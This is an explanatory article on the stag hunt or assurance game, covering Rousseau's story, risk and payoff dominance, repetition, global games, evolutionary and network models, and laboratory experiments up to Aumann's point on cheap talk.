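# The stag hunt: trust, risk dominance and assurance in coordination problems

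## What is a stag hunt, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

The stag hunt, or assurance game, is a standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together. Either can instead catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Both do best by hunting the stag together, so neither gains by cheating, but each may sensibly refuse if he doubts that the other will do his part. Economists and philosophers use the game to study cooperation that depends on trust, and usually contrast it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating.

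### Rousseau's story

The name comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which he guesses at how people lived before property and government. He supposes experience had taught them that everyone acts for his own well-being, so they could recognize the few occasions when a shared interest made it reasonable to rely on others. They joined forces on those occasions, without obligation, and parted afterward. His example is a deer hunt. Everyone saw that to take the deer he must "abide faithfully by his post", but if a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it without scruple and cared little that his companions lost their prey.

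Rousseau puts this down to a lack of foresight. He says these people hardly thought about the next day, so they understood a common undertaking only as far as it served their immediate interest. He adds that such dealings needed a language hardly more refined than that of crows or monkeys. The hunter in the passage leaves because there is a hare, and Rousseau never describes him wondering whether the others will stay.

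The modern game is about that wondering, so it is a reconstruction. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), the philosopher Brian Skyrms lists what Rousseau leaves open: what a hare and a share of the deer are worth, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might both go after the hare. Some answers turn the story into a different game. Say a share of the deer is worth 6 and a hare 3. If the hunt succeeds two times in three when everyone stays, staying is worth 4 on average, and a hunter who is sure of his companions should stay. If it succeeds only two times in five, staying is worth 2.4, so everyone is better off chasing hares and there is no problem of cooperation to solve.

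Suppose instead that each hunter gets 4 if they all stay and 3 if they all chase hares, but a hunter who leaves alone gets 5. A hunter then gains by leaving even when he is certain that the rest will stay, which makes the story a prisoner's dilemma. Rousseau's text gives this reading some support, since the hunter's companions are apparently still at their posts when he deserts them.

### The game in numbers

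A game in the technical sense consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. Skyrms gives the two-person stag hunt these payoffs:

| Your payoff | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but they may not reach it, because each has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

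Suppose you think your partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then yields 4*p* on average, since you get 4 if your partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare yields 3 regardless. Stag is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 3/4. This threshold is the required confidence, and it is high here. If you think your partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, you can expect only 2 from stag, so hare is the better choice. This is why game theorists call hare the risk-dominant choice in this game.

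To compare games, it helps to have letters for the payoffs. Write *R* for what a player gets when both hunt stag, *T* for hunting hare against a stag hunter, *P* for when both hunt hare, and *S* for hunting stag against a hare hunter. In the table *R* is 4, *T* and *P* are both 3, and *S* is 0. The same reasoning as before gives the required confidence in general:

(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

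Here *P* − *S* is what a player loses by hunting stag when the other hunts hare, and *R* − *T* is what he loses by hunting hare when the other hunts stag. With Skyrms's numbers these losses are 3 and 1, so the formula again gives 3/4. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident a player must be that the other will hunt stag before hunting stag is worthwhile.

A game is a stag hunt when *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*. *T* can be larger than *P* because, as Skyrms points out, a hare hunter has less competition when the other player hunts stag. The economist Vincent Crawford (2017) uses such a game in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*. The payoffs are 9 for a shared stag, 8 for hare against a stag hunter, 7 for hare against another hare hunter and 0 for a lone stag hunter. The confidence a player needs to hunt stag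 rises to 7/8. Both games also have an equilibrium in which the players choose at random, each hunting stag with a probability equal to the required confidence, but Crawford sets it aside as arguably irrelevant to how people behave.

### Doubt and temptation

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers two robbers in separate cells the same terms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). If only one confesses, that robber goes free (*T*) and the other serves a long sentence (*S*). If both confess, both get early parole (*P*). If both stay silent, both get token sentences (*R*). Staying silent is cooperation and confessing is defection. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. The payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

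| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Order of payoffs | *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S* | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* |
| Best reply to a cooperator | Cooperate | Defect |
| Best reply to a defector | Defect | Defect |
| Equilibria without random choice | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both defect |

The payoff orderings differ in the place of *T*, which changes the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can tell from his own payoffs alone that he should defect. He should defect even when he is certain the other will cooperate, because betraying a cooperator gives him his highest payoff. In a stag hunt, a player with the same certainty should cooperate, so the obstacle is doubt about what the other player will do.

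Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates both games with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each should row if the other does and rest if the other rests. Skyrms gives this game the payoffs *R* = 3, *T* = 2, *P* = 2 and *S* = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the men sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, and are very tired. Both would like to be across the lake, but each would rather not row, whatever the other does. Skyrms changes only *T* for this game, from 2 to 4.

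The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics think the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in it, so the problem of reaching it has no solution. On this view, the stag hunt is the better model for cases where cooperation is hard but possible. How well it fits a given case depends on whether *R* exceeds *T*. We can't tell this from people's failure to cooperate, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in both games.

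### From two rowers to a thousand neighbours

The rowing-boat example comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which predates Rousseau's discourse. Two men pull at the oars by convention, though they have made each other no promises. Skyrms finds a stag hunt in another of Hume's examples. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily learn the other's mind and each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it.

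A simple calculation supports him. If the payoffs are still 4, 3 and 0 and the project needs everyone, joining a two-person project is worthwhile only when the other person is more than 75 percent likely to do his part. In a group of ten, all nine others must do their parts. If they act independently and are equally likely to do so, the threshold for each of them is about 97 percent. In a group of a thousand, it is about 99.97 percent. The threshold rises because each person has to rely on more people, even though nobody is greedier or has more to gain by staying away.

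The name "assurance game" goes back to Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes the two many-person games that Sen distinguished. In the "isolation paradox", each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if everyone else cooperates.

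Paying for a small public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute, can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose four households on a street that floods each have 3 units of money, which they can keep or put towards a wall. The wall holds only if all four pay, and each household then ends up with protection worth 4. A household that keeps its money has 3, and one that pays when another doesn't has 0. These are the hunters' payoffs with four players, so a household will want to pay if it is sure the other three will.

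Now suppose that every payment raises the wall a little and is worth 1 to every household on the street. If all four households pay, each ends up with 4, compared with 3 if nobody pays. But a household that pays gives up 3 and gets back 1, so it is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay, whatever its neighbours do. If the other three pay and it doesn't, it ends up with 6. Assurances that the others will pay don't remove this incentive, so the households need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 2 for not paying.

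### How repetition turns one game into the other

Payoffs can also change because people meet again. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes describes a character, the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement. Hobbes answers that no society would accept a known breaker of agreements except by mistake. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) treats this as a claim about repeated games and works it out exactly.

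The prisoner's dilemma of the tired rowers, with *R* = 3, *S* = 1, *T* = 4 and *P* = 2, can be repeated with the same partner. If there is a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, a pair can expect 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds in all, including the first. Suppose also that players have only two strategies. They can cooperate until the other defects and defect from then on, which Skyrms calls Trigger, or they can always defect.

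- Two Trigger players cooperate throughout and get 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each.
- Two players who always defect get 2 × 2.5 = 5 each.
- When the two strategies meet, the Trigger player gets 1 in the opening round and 2 in each later one, for 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.
- The defector in that pair gets 4 and then 2 in each later round, for 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.

In the game as a whole, then, *R* is 7.5, *T* is 7, *P* is 5 and *S* is 4. That is the order of a stag hunt. Against a Trigger player betrayal no longer pays, because the gain in the opening round is smaller than the loss of cooperation afterwards. The formula gives a required confidence of 1/(0.5 + 1), or 2/3. (In the 2004 book Skyrms subtracts 1 from each of the original payoffs, and the required confidence comes out the same.)

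For these payoffs, if *d* is the chance of another round, the confidence required to cooperate is (1 − *d*)/*d*. At *d* = 0.5 the required confidence is 1, and at lower values of *d*, as Skyrms notes, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The required confidence falls to a third at *d* = 0.75 and a ninth at *d* = 0.9. A high enough chance of another round therefore makes cooperation a good bet even for someone who doubts that others will cooperate.

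When the chance of another round is 0.6, though, Hobbes's answer will not persuade a Foole who believes that he is surrounded by Fooles. Repetition has, in Skyrms's word, "transformed" the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the one in the stag hunt, without solving it. The calculation also simplifies heavily by assuming that the chance of another round never changes, which Skyrms himself calls somewhat far-fetched, and that the players have only two strategies, when a real repeated game has a great many.

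Skyrms describes a similar change in a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in 1964. Pairs of mice colonise haystacks, play a prisoner's dilemma there and breed according to their payoffs until the farmer clears the stacks in spring. With *R* = 2, *S* = 0, *T* = 3 and *P* = 1, and stacks that last for one generation, defectors take over. If the stacks last for two generations, a pair of cooperators doubles its numbers twice, and the payoffs, counted as descendants per founding mouse, become *R* = 4, *S* = 0, *T* = 3 and *P* = 1. This makes the founders' game a stag hunt, in which cooperators outbreed defectors if they make up more than half of the mice that settle the stacks.

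### Is the social contract a stag hunt?

Skyrms's largest claim is about political philosophy. Social contract theories explain or justify government as something that people in a "state of nature", without government, would agree to. Skyrms argues that the state of nature and life under the contract must both be equilibria, since otherwise the first would be easy to leave and the second would not last. Working to set up the contract is risky, because the effort is wasted if others don't join in, while carrying on as before is safe. Moving from the state of nature to the contract is therefore a move from hunting hare to hunting stag. Following the economist Ken Binmore, Skyrms extends this to reform, with the status quo in place of the state of nature.

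The argument explains why a society can stay stuck in an arrangement that nobody likes, even if nobody wants to exploit anyone. But it assumes that people will keep to the contract once the others do, which isn't true of many real cooperation problems. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) observes that game theorists have usually modelled public goods such as national defence and environmental protection as many-person prisoner's dilemmas. Other cases fall between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. If the street's wall would hold with three payments out of four, a household whose three neighbours have all paid can keep its 3 and still enjoy a wall worth 4. It would pay if its payment decided whether the wall held, and free-ride otherwise.

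The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit that is more directly relevant to social contract theory. People in Hobbes's state of nature, which the contract is supposed to end, would all be better off if everyone disarmed. But a single person who kept his weapons could subjugate the rest. He would do better than under general disarmament, and they would be worse off than before they disarmed. The temptation payoff *T* is therefore again higher than *R*, the reward for mutual cooperation.

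Skyrms can reply that such a person has to go on living among the people he betrayed, and that over a long enough future the temptation disappears, as it does for the rowers. That works where people notice a betrayal and can still punish it, which is doubtful if the betrayer has already subjugated them. It is also harder in large groups because, as Hammond notes, when one person's conduct has a negligible effect on how many people comply overall, defecting may remain the better choice however many others cooperate, unless the reward for cooperating jumps when everybody does. Hume's two neighbours would each see at once that the other had stopped digging, but among a thousand neighbours, one who didn't dig might go unnoticed and would still benefit if the meadow were drained.

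## Why might players settle on the safer outcome instead of the better one?

Hunting stag together and hunting hare are both Nash equilibria, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. Game theorists have devised stricter tests to rule out implausible equilibria, but both outcomes pass them because a player who deviates alone from either one is strictly worse off. Predicting what players will do therefore requires a theory about what they expect of each other. When the payoffs are 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, many of these theories favour hare. How far to trust them depends on what the theories assume about people's mistakes, whom people copy and whom they meet.

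### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to select a single equilibrium for every game. One of their criteria is payoff dominance, which an equilibrium has if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players hunt stag.

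Their other criterion, risk dominance, is based on what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. Our hunters would each lose 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and hare is risk-dominant.

In general, hare is risk-dominant in a symmetric stag hunt when (*P* − *S*)² is greater than (*R* − *T*)². Both differences are positive, so this means *P* − *S* is greater than *R* − *T*, which is true exactly when the required confidence is above one half. When the players' payoffs differ, each square is replaced by the product of the two players' differences. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to one hunter but only 0.5 to the other. The first still needs to be 75 percent confident, but the second needs only 12.5 percent.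 The products are 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 for stag and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for hare, so stag is now risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten also described how players might reason their way to the risk-dominant outcome, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993) set out the steps in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. An observer doesn't know how likely each hunter thinks the other is to hunt stag, so he treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter goes for the stag only if he thinks the chance that his partner will do the same is above 3/4, so the observer expects him to hunt stag one time in four. The hunters can work this out too. Against a partner who hunts stag one time in four, stag yields 1 on average and hare yields 3, so both hunt hare.

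Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance first because, they argued, rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality. Others might add that the hunters know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson think this reasoning nearly assumes its conclusion. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a certain other person accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is payoff-dominant, but you would need to be 90 percent confident that the other person will accept just to expect to break even. They think many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

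Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that talking might not be enough to bring players to the better outcome, so that a theorist who wants payoff dominance has to build it into the definition of rationality. Harsanyi later gave up payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he uses the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one. The theory doesn't compare how well off the players are in different equilibria.

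There is a good reason to leave that comparison out of a theory that is supposed to rest on individual choice. Suppose that anyone who hunts hare also leaves 2 units of food for the other player. Two hare hunters now get 5 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 2, so payoff dominance switches from stag to hare. But a player still gains 1 by choosing stag if the other hunts stag and loses 3 if he doesn't, so he still needs 3/4 confidence that the other will hunt stag. A player who considers only what his own choice will change has no reason to act differently in the two games.

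### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

Harsanyi and Selten's theory assumes that the hunters start out in doubt. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, give a reason for the doubt. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. For two players with two actions each, they proved that as the errors shrink to nothing, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action. The proof uses only repeated elimination of dominated strategies, in which players rule out any choice that is worse whatever the other does, then any that is worse once those are gone, and so on.

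Suppose a shared stag is still worth 4, but the value of a hare depends on how many hares are in the forest. Before the hunters look around, every hare value in a range from below 0 to above 4 is equally likely. Each hunter then makes his own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, whatever he expects of the other.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. If it is higher, the other hunts hare. Stag therefore has at most an even chance of success and is worth at most 2, so he hunts hare too. The same goes for a hunter whose estimate is slightly below 4.
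3. Suppose this has established that everyone with an estimate above 3.9 hunts hare. A hunter who estimates 3.9 is now in the position that the hunter at 4 was in, and again stag is worth at most 2 to him. The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 2.
4. At the other end, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag. The same argument in reverse pushes that cut-off up to 2.

Both hunters therefore hunt stag if hares seem to be worth less than 2 and hare if they seem to be worth more. At a value of 3 they hunt hare, however small the errors are. Each hunter may be practically certain that a shared stag is worth more than a hare, but they lack common knowledge of it, which would require each to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. As van Damme and Carlsson explain, a hunter refuses to hunt stag because he thinks the other may think that he may think, and so on, that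 the hares are too good to pass up.

The argument holds only if the hunters are uncertain about the same thing. In Rousseau's story, a hare happens to pass one hunter, and that luck is private to him. Van Damme and Carlsson model this case too. Suppose a hare is normally worth 3, but each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across one worth more than 4. Hunting stag unless such a hare turns up is then an equilibrium, provided the chance is at most 25 percent for two hunters or about 3 percent for ten. Always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't determine which one the hunters will choose. Van Damme and Carlsson say that only the particular situation can determine which kind of uncertainty to assume.

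The hunters' prior expectations also matter. According to lecture notes on global games from MIT OpenCourseWare, players settle on the risk-dominant outcome when their private estimates become very precise while their prior expectations stay vague. If both become more precise in the right proportion, the cut-off can be almost anywhere, depending on those expectations.

The theories agree for two players but disagree for larger groups. Each gives a cut-off for the value of a hare, above which hunters choose hare over stag. If ten hunters must all take part, uncertainty about a hare's value lowers the cut-off from 2 to 0.4, because a hunter whose estimate is at the cut-off sees only one chance in ten that all nine others have lower estimates and will hunt stag. Harsanyi and Selten's theory puts the cut-off at about 0.7. The product rule, which multiplies the losses from deviating as in the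 two-player test, would leave it at 2 for a group of any size. All three predict hare if a hare is worth 3, but if it is worth 1, the product rule predicts stag and the other two predict hare.

### Rare mistakes in a large population

In 1993 the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, derived risk dominance while assuming much less of the players. In a simple example, 100 people play the 4, 3, 0 game with each other round after round, and each person chooses the action that would have done best against the others' choices in the previous round. If more than about 75 of them hunt stag in the first round, everyone hunts stag from then on, and if fewer do, everyone hunts hare from then on.

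If each player has a small chance of choosing the wrong action in any round, mistakes will usually be few, and the population will correct them in the next round. Moving from all-hare to all-stag takes about 75 simultaneous errors, but the reverse takes only about 25. The 25 corresponds to the basin of attraction of stag, which is one minus the required confidence. If each person errs one time in a hundred, 25 simultaneous errors are about 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as 75. The population will occasionally move in either direction, but it will spend almost all of its time hunting hare.

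Game theorists call all-hare stochastically stable. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) define a state as stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that the population spends in it doesn't shrink to zero as errors become rarer and rarer.

The conclusion depends on people being equally prone to error in both states. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if error rates can differ between states, either equilibrium can be the stable one, depending on the rates. Suppose hare hunters are dissatisfied and try something else one time in a hundred, while contented stag hunters do so one time in a hundred million. The chance of 75 errors among the hare hunters in one round is then about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁷, far greater than the chance of 25 errors among the stag hunters, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷,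 so stag prevails.

How people learn also matters. In a model that Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo published in the same year, players meet one partner at a time and copy whichever action earned more on average. If everyone hunts hare and two people who happen to meet both try stag by mistake, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, and the rest may copy them. Two errors can therefore be enough to leave all-hare, but leaving all-stag takes at least 21, because with fewer errors enough stag hunters still meet each other to keep their average at 3 or more. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, players instead work out which action would do best against the population as a whole, and a single pair of successful stag hunters doesn't change that.

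Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. Mohammadi and colleagues suppose that players value an uncertain payoff *X* at (1/β) log E[exp(β*X*)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the ordinary average. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, and a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones. For our hunters, β = 1 lowers the required confidence from 0.75 to about 0.36, so leaving hare now takes fewer errors than leaving stag. With β = −1, the required confidence rises to about 0.97. Stag becomes the stable outcome once β passes about 0.61.

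Even where hare wins in the long run, the switch may take too long to matter. With 100 people who each err one time in a hundred, the chance of 25 errors in the same round is less than one in 10²⁶. A population that started with stag and played once a second would probably keep hunting stag for many times the present age of the universe. Its behavior over any period we could observe depends on where it started.

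### Who meets whom

The wait is so long because everyone responds to the whole population. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that it can be short if people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. A stag hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he switches. If two neighbours both hunt hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and hare hunting spreads by one person at each end in every round. It reaches everyone after 49 rounds. At the same error rate, the chance that some pair of neighbours will start this is about one in a hundred in each round. A group of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters shrinks from its ends in the same way.

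Skyrms took this as bad news for the social contract, since small communities are where one would hope to see cooperation begin. But he also describes an arrangement of neighbours that gives a different result. A central figure, the Huntsman, plays with everyone else and changes his strategy much less often than they do. If everyone hunts hare and the Huntsman switches to stag by chance, the others will probably all follow him within two rounds. The same happens if he switches from stag to hare. Because one person's error is enough to move the group in either direction, it spends about half its time on each. Skyrms calls this only a small glimmer of light, since the Huntsman can ruin cooperation as easily as he can start it.

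In all these models, people must play with whomever they are given. *Learning to Network* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2004) lets them learn whom to visit. Each day, every member of a small group visits one other member, chosen at random at first. The two play a stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0.75 and 0, a quarter of those used so far. Each adds his payoff to a running total for that partner, and the larger the total, the more likely he is to visit that partner again.

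At first, if half the group hunts stag, a stag hunter gets 0.5 per meeting on average and a hare hunter 0.75. But stag hunters get nothing from visiting hare hunters, so they soon visit only each other and get 1 every time. Hare hunters end up together too, though they earn the same from anyone. Once stag hunters stop visiting them, they receive visits only from other hare hunters, so only those visits strengthen their ties. Skyrms and Pemantle simulated six stag hunters and six hare hunters in a three-person version with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, where older payoffs gradually count for less. In all 1,000 trials, the chance that a stag hunter would visit a hare hunter fell below half a percent within 50 rounds.

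The next step is to let people change what they hunt. Every so often, a member of the group looks around and copies the other strategy if it is doing better. What happens depends on how often:

| Chance of looking around | Everyone ends up hunting stag | Everyone ends up hunting hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22% of trials | 78% of trials |
| 1 in 100 | 71% of trials | 29% of trials |

If people copy each other quickly, they do so while meetings are still more or less random, when hunting hare gives the higher payoff. Slower copying gives stag hunters time to find each other, after which hunting stag is the better strategy to copy. Skyrms and Pemantle found the same pattern when people learned both whom to visit and what to hunt from their own payoffs, without copying anyone.

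So stag hunting can still lose out to hare hunting in this model if people change their strategies faster than they change their partners. It can also fail to spread. Skyrms notes that if people never look around and only choose the best reply to the last person they met, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never interact. Stag hunting also needs more than one stag hunter at the start, because a single one has no partner to find.

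The model's assumptions about time also favor stag hunters. Nobody can turn a visitor away, but everyone has time for every meeting, so a stag hunter visited by a hare hunter loses only the effort of a failed hunt. If each person had time for only one hunt a day, stag hunters would miss successful hunts when hare hunters visited, and they would need some way to refuse them.

### Watching the other hunter prepare

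Such a refusal is central to *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026), which models players who can't choose their partner. The model starts from the observation that people have to prepare before they act, and that others can often see them doing it. Each hunter packs either stag-hunting gear or rabbit nets, then gets an imperfect look at what the other has packed. If both are content, the hunt goes ahead. If either objects, both pack again, and the delay makes whatever they eventually catch worth a little less to them.

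Packing nets every time is still an equilibrium if nobody makes mistakes. But suppose the other hunter packs for stag by mistake one time in a hundred. You can then pack for stag every time and object whenever you see nets, until he brings stag gear. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and a perfect view of his gear, this beats settling for hare if each delay reduces your payoff by less than about a third of one percent. Kuhle proves that, for payoffs ranked *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* > 0, when both players make such mistakes, the probability that they end up hunting stag together approaches 1 in every equilibrium as the view becomes perfect and the loss from each delay falls to zero, even when hare is risk-dominant.

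In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's population, someone who tries stag among hare hunters gets nothing. In Kuhle's model he can call off the hunt and lose only time, so rare mistakes favour stag. He loses that protection if the other player can force the hunt to go ahead. If forcing carries no penalty, both hunting hare is an equilibrium again, provided that mistakes are rare enough. If the penalty is greater than *T*, the most that a hare hunter could gain by forcing the hunt, the result in favour of stag holds again.

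A small cost may not deter players from forcing the hunt. Kuhle gives an example with payoffs close to those of our hunters: 4 for a shared stag, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, 2.9 when both hunt hare, and 0.1 for hunting stag alone. Each view of the other's gear is 99 percent accurate, and forcing costs 0.01. A hare hunter who thinks he sees stag gear forces the hunt at once to secure the extra 0.1 he gets when the other hunts stag. Anyone who packs for stag and waits for a willing partner will therefore probably hunt alone, so both players keep packing nets.

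## What do people, other animals and AI agents do in stag hunts?

The share of people who choose stag ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the experiment, and people don't reliably make the risk-dominant choice. The required confidence explains a good part of the variation in this share, but it also matters whether the players can talk, how large the group is and what else they are deciding at the time.

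### Early failures

Russell Cooper and three other economists published the first stag hunt experiment in 1992. A player earned 1,000 points if both players hunted stag, 800 for hunting hare whatever the other player did, and nothing for hunting stag alone. Stag therefore had the higher expected score only if the other player was more than 80 percent likely to choose it too. Players changed partners between rounds, and no pair hunted stag together in the last 11 of the 22 rounds.

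Two years earlier, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had seen a similar failure in the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with more players and more actions. Each person picks an effort level from 1 to 7 and earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone in the group picks, minus 10 cents times their own level. If everyone picks 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 70 cents. Someone who picks 7 while another person picks 1 earns only 10 cents. Groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest level, but most pairs who stayed together reached the highest.

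Group size matters here for the same reason as in Hume's meadow. If 1 and 7 were the only levels, picking 7 instead of 1 would risk 60 cents to gain 60. A player would therefore need to be 50 percent confident that a single partner would pick 7, but about 95 percent confident in each of 14 people acting independently. Pairs who stayed together had another advantage, because a player could pick a high level in one round to encourage the partner to do the same in the next.

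### How much the payoffs explain

These results persuaded many economists that people settle on the risk-dominant outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) tested this on pooled data from 970 people in eight experiments in which players changed partners and couldn't send messages. People chose stag more often when its basin of attraction (one minus the required confidence) was larger, and the relationship was stronger in the eighth round than in the first.

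Three of the eight experiments included our 4, 3, 0 game with the payoffs on a different scale. In that game, 60 percent of players chose stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth, even though hare is risk-dominant. But among sessions where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Most of the pooled games had a basin between 0.2 and 0.33, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Seventy students saw 16 stag hunts on the screen at once and made a choice in each, for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. A shared stag always paid 90 (*R*) and two hare hunters always got 60 each (*P*), while *T* and *S* varied. In half the games *T* was lower than *P*, so a hare hunter did worse if the other player hunted stag. That breaks the payoff ordering given earlier, but both hunting stag and both hunting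 hare are still equilibria. Seven of the games show the pattern:

| *T* | *S* | Basin of stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 40 | 0.69 | 84% | 96% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.77 | 84% | 97% |

Stag is risk-dominant in the last four of these games, but in the one with a basin of 0.53, only 40 percent chose it by the end. So risk dominance isn't enough to get most people to choose stag. It also doesn't determine what a particular group will do. In the game with *T* = 25 and *S* = 10, one session rose above 90 percent stag and another fell below 20 percent.

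The second and third rows are also out of order. Half the players still chose stag in the game with a basin of 0.20, compared with a tenth in the game with a basin of 0.33. One likely reason is that players lost 20 points from a failed stag hunt in the first of these games and 50 in the second. The basin depends only on the ratio between the two possible losses, but people may also care how large the losses are.

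Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the results. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances of winning $35 instead of in money, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. These students behaved almost identically to those paid in money.

The number of games on the screen affected how people played. In the game with *T* = 65 and *S* = 20, which has a basin of 0.38, 20 percent of those facing all 16 games chose stag in the last round. People who played only that game chose stag far more often, and more so with experience. To test whether this was because a single game is simpler, the researchers added three more actions to it, but people still chose stag about as often relative to hare. There were signs that the games influenced each other, since in the first round people were more likely to choose stag in a game if stag had a large basin in the games next to it on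 the screen.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, describes two games with the same gains and losses from switching and the same required confidence, about 54 percent. The games differ in the gap between the payoff when both players hunt stag and the payoff when both hunt hare. By round 75, 50 percent of players chose stag in the game with the smaller gap and 88 percent in the game with the larger one. Silva also pooled ten experiments and found that the gap helps to predict choices more generally. Harsanyi's later theory therefore leaves out a factor that affects how real players choose, because it ignores this gap.

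### Do promises help?

In Cooper's experiment, both players hunted stag 53 percent of the time when one of them could send a message first, and 90 percent when both could. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they weren't binding and didn't directly affect payoffs. But players had little reason to lie, because a hare hunter got 800 points whatever the other player did and so gained nothing by luring them into hunting stag.

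In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a stag hunt with the same payoffs as Crawford's game: 9 for a shared stag, 8 or 7 for hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. Artemis wants Calliope to believe her even if she secretly plans to hunt hare. If Calliope believes her, Artemis gets 9 instead of 0 by hunting stag, or 8 instead of 7 by hunting hare. She will make the promise either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

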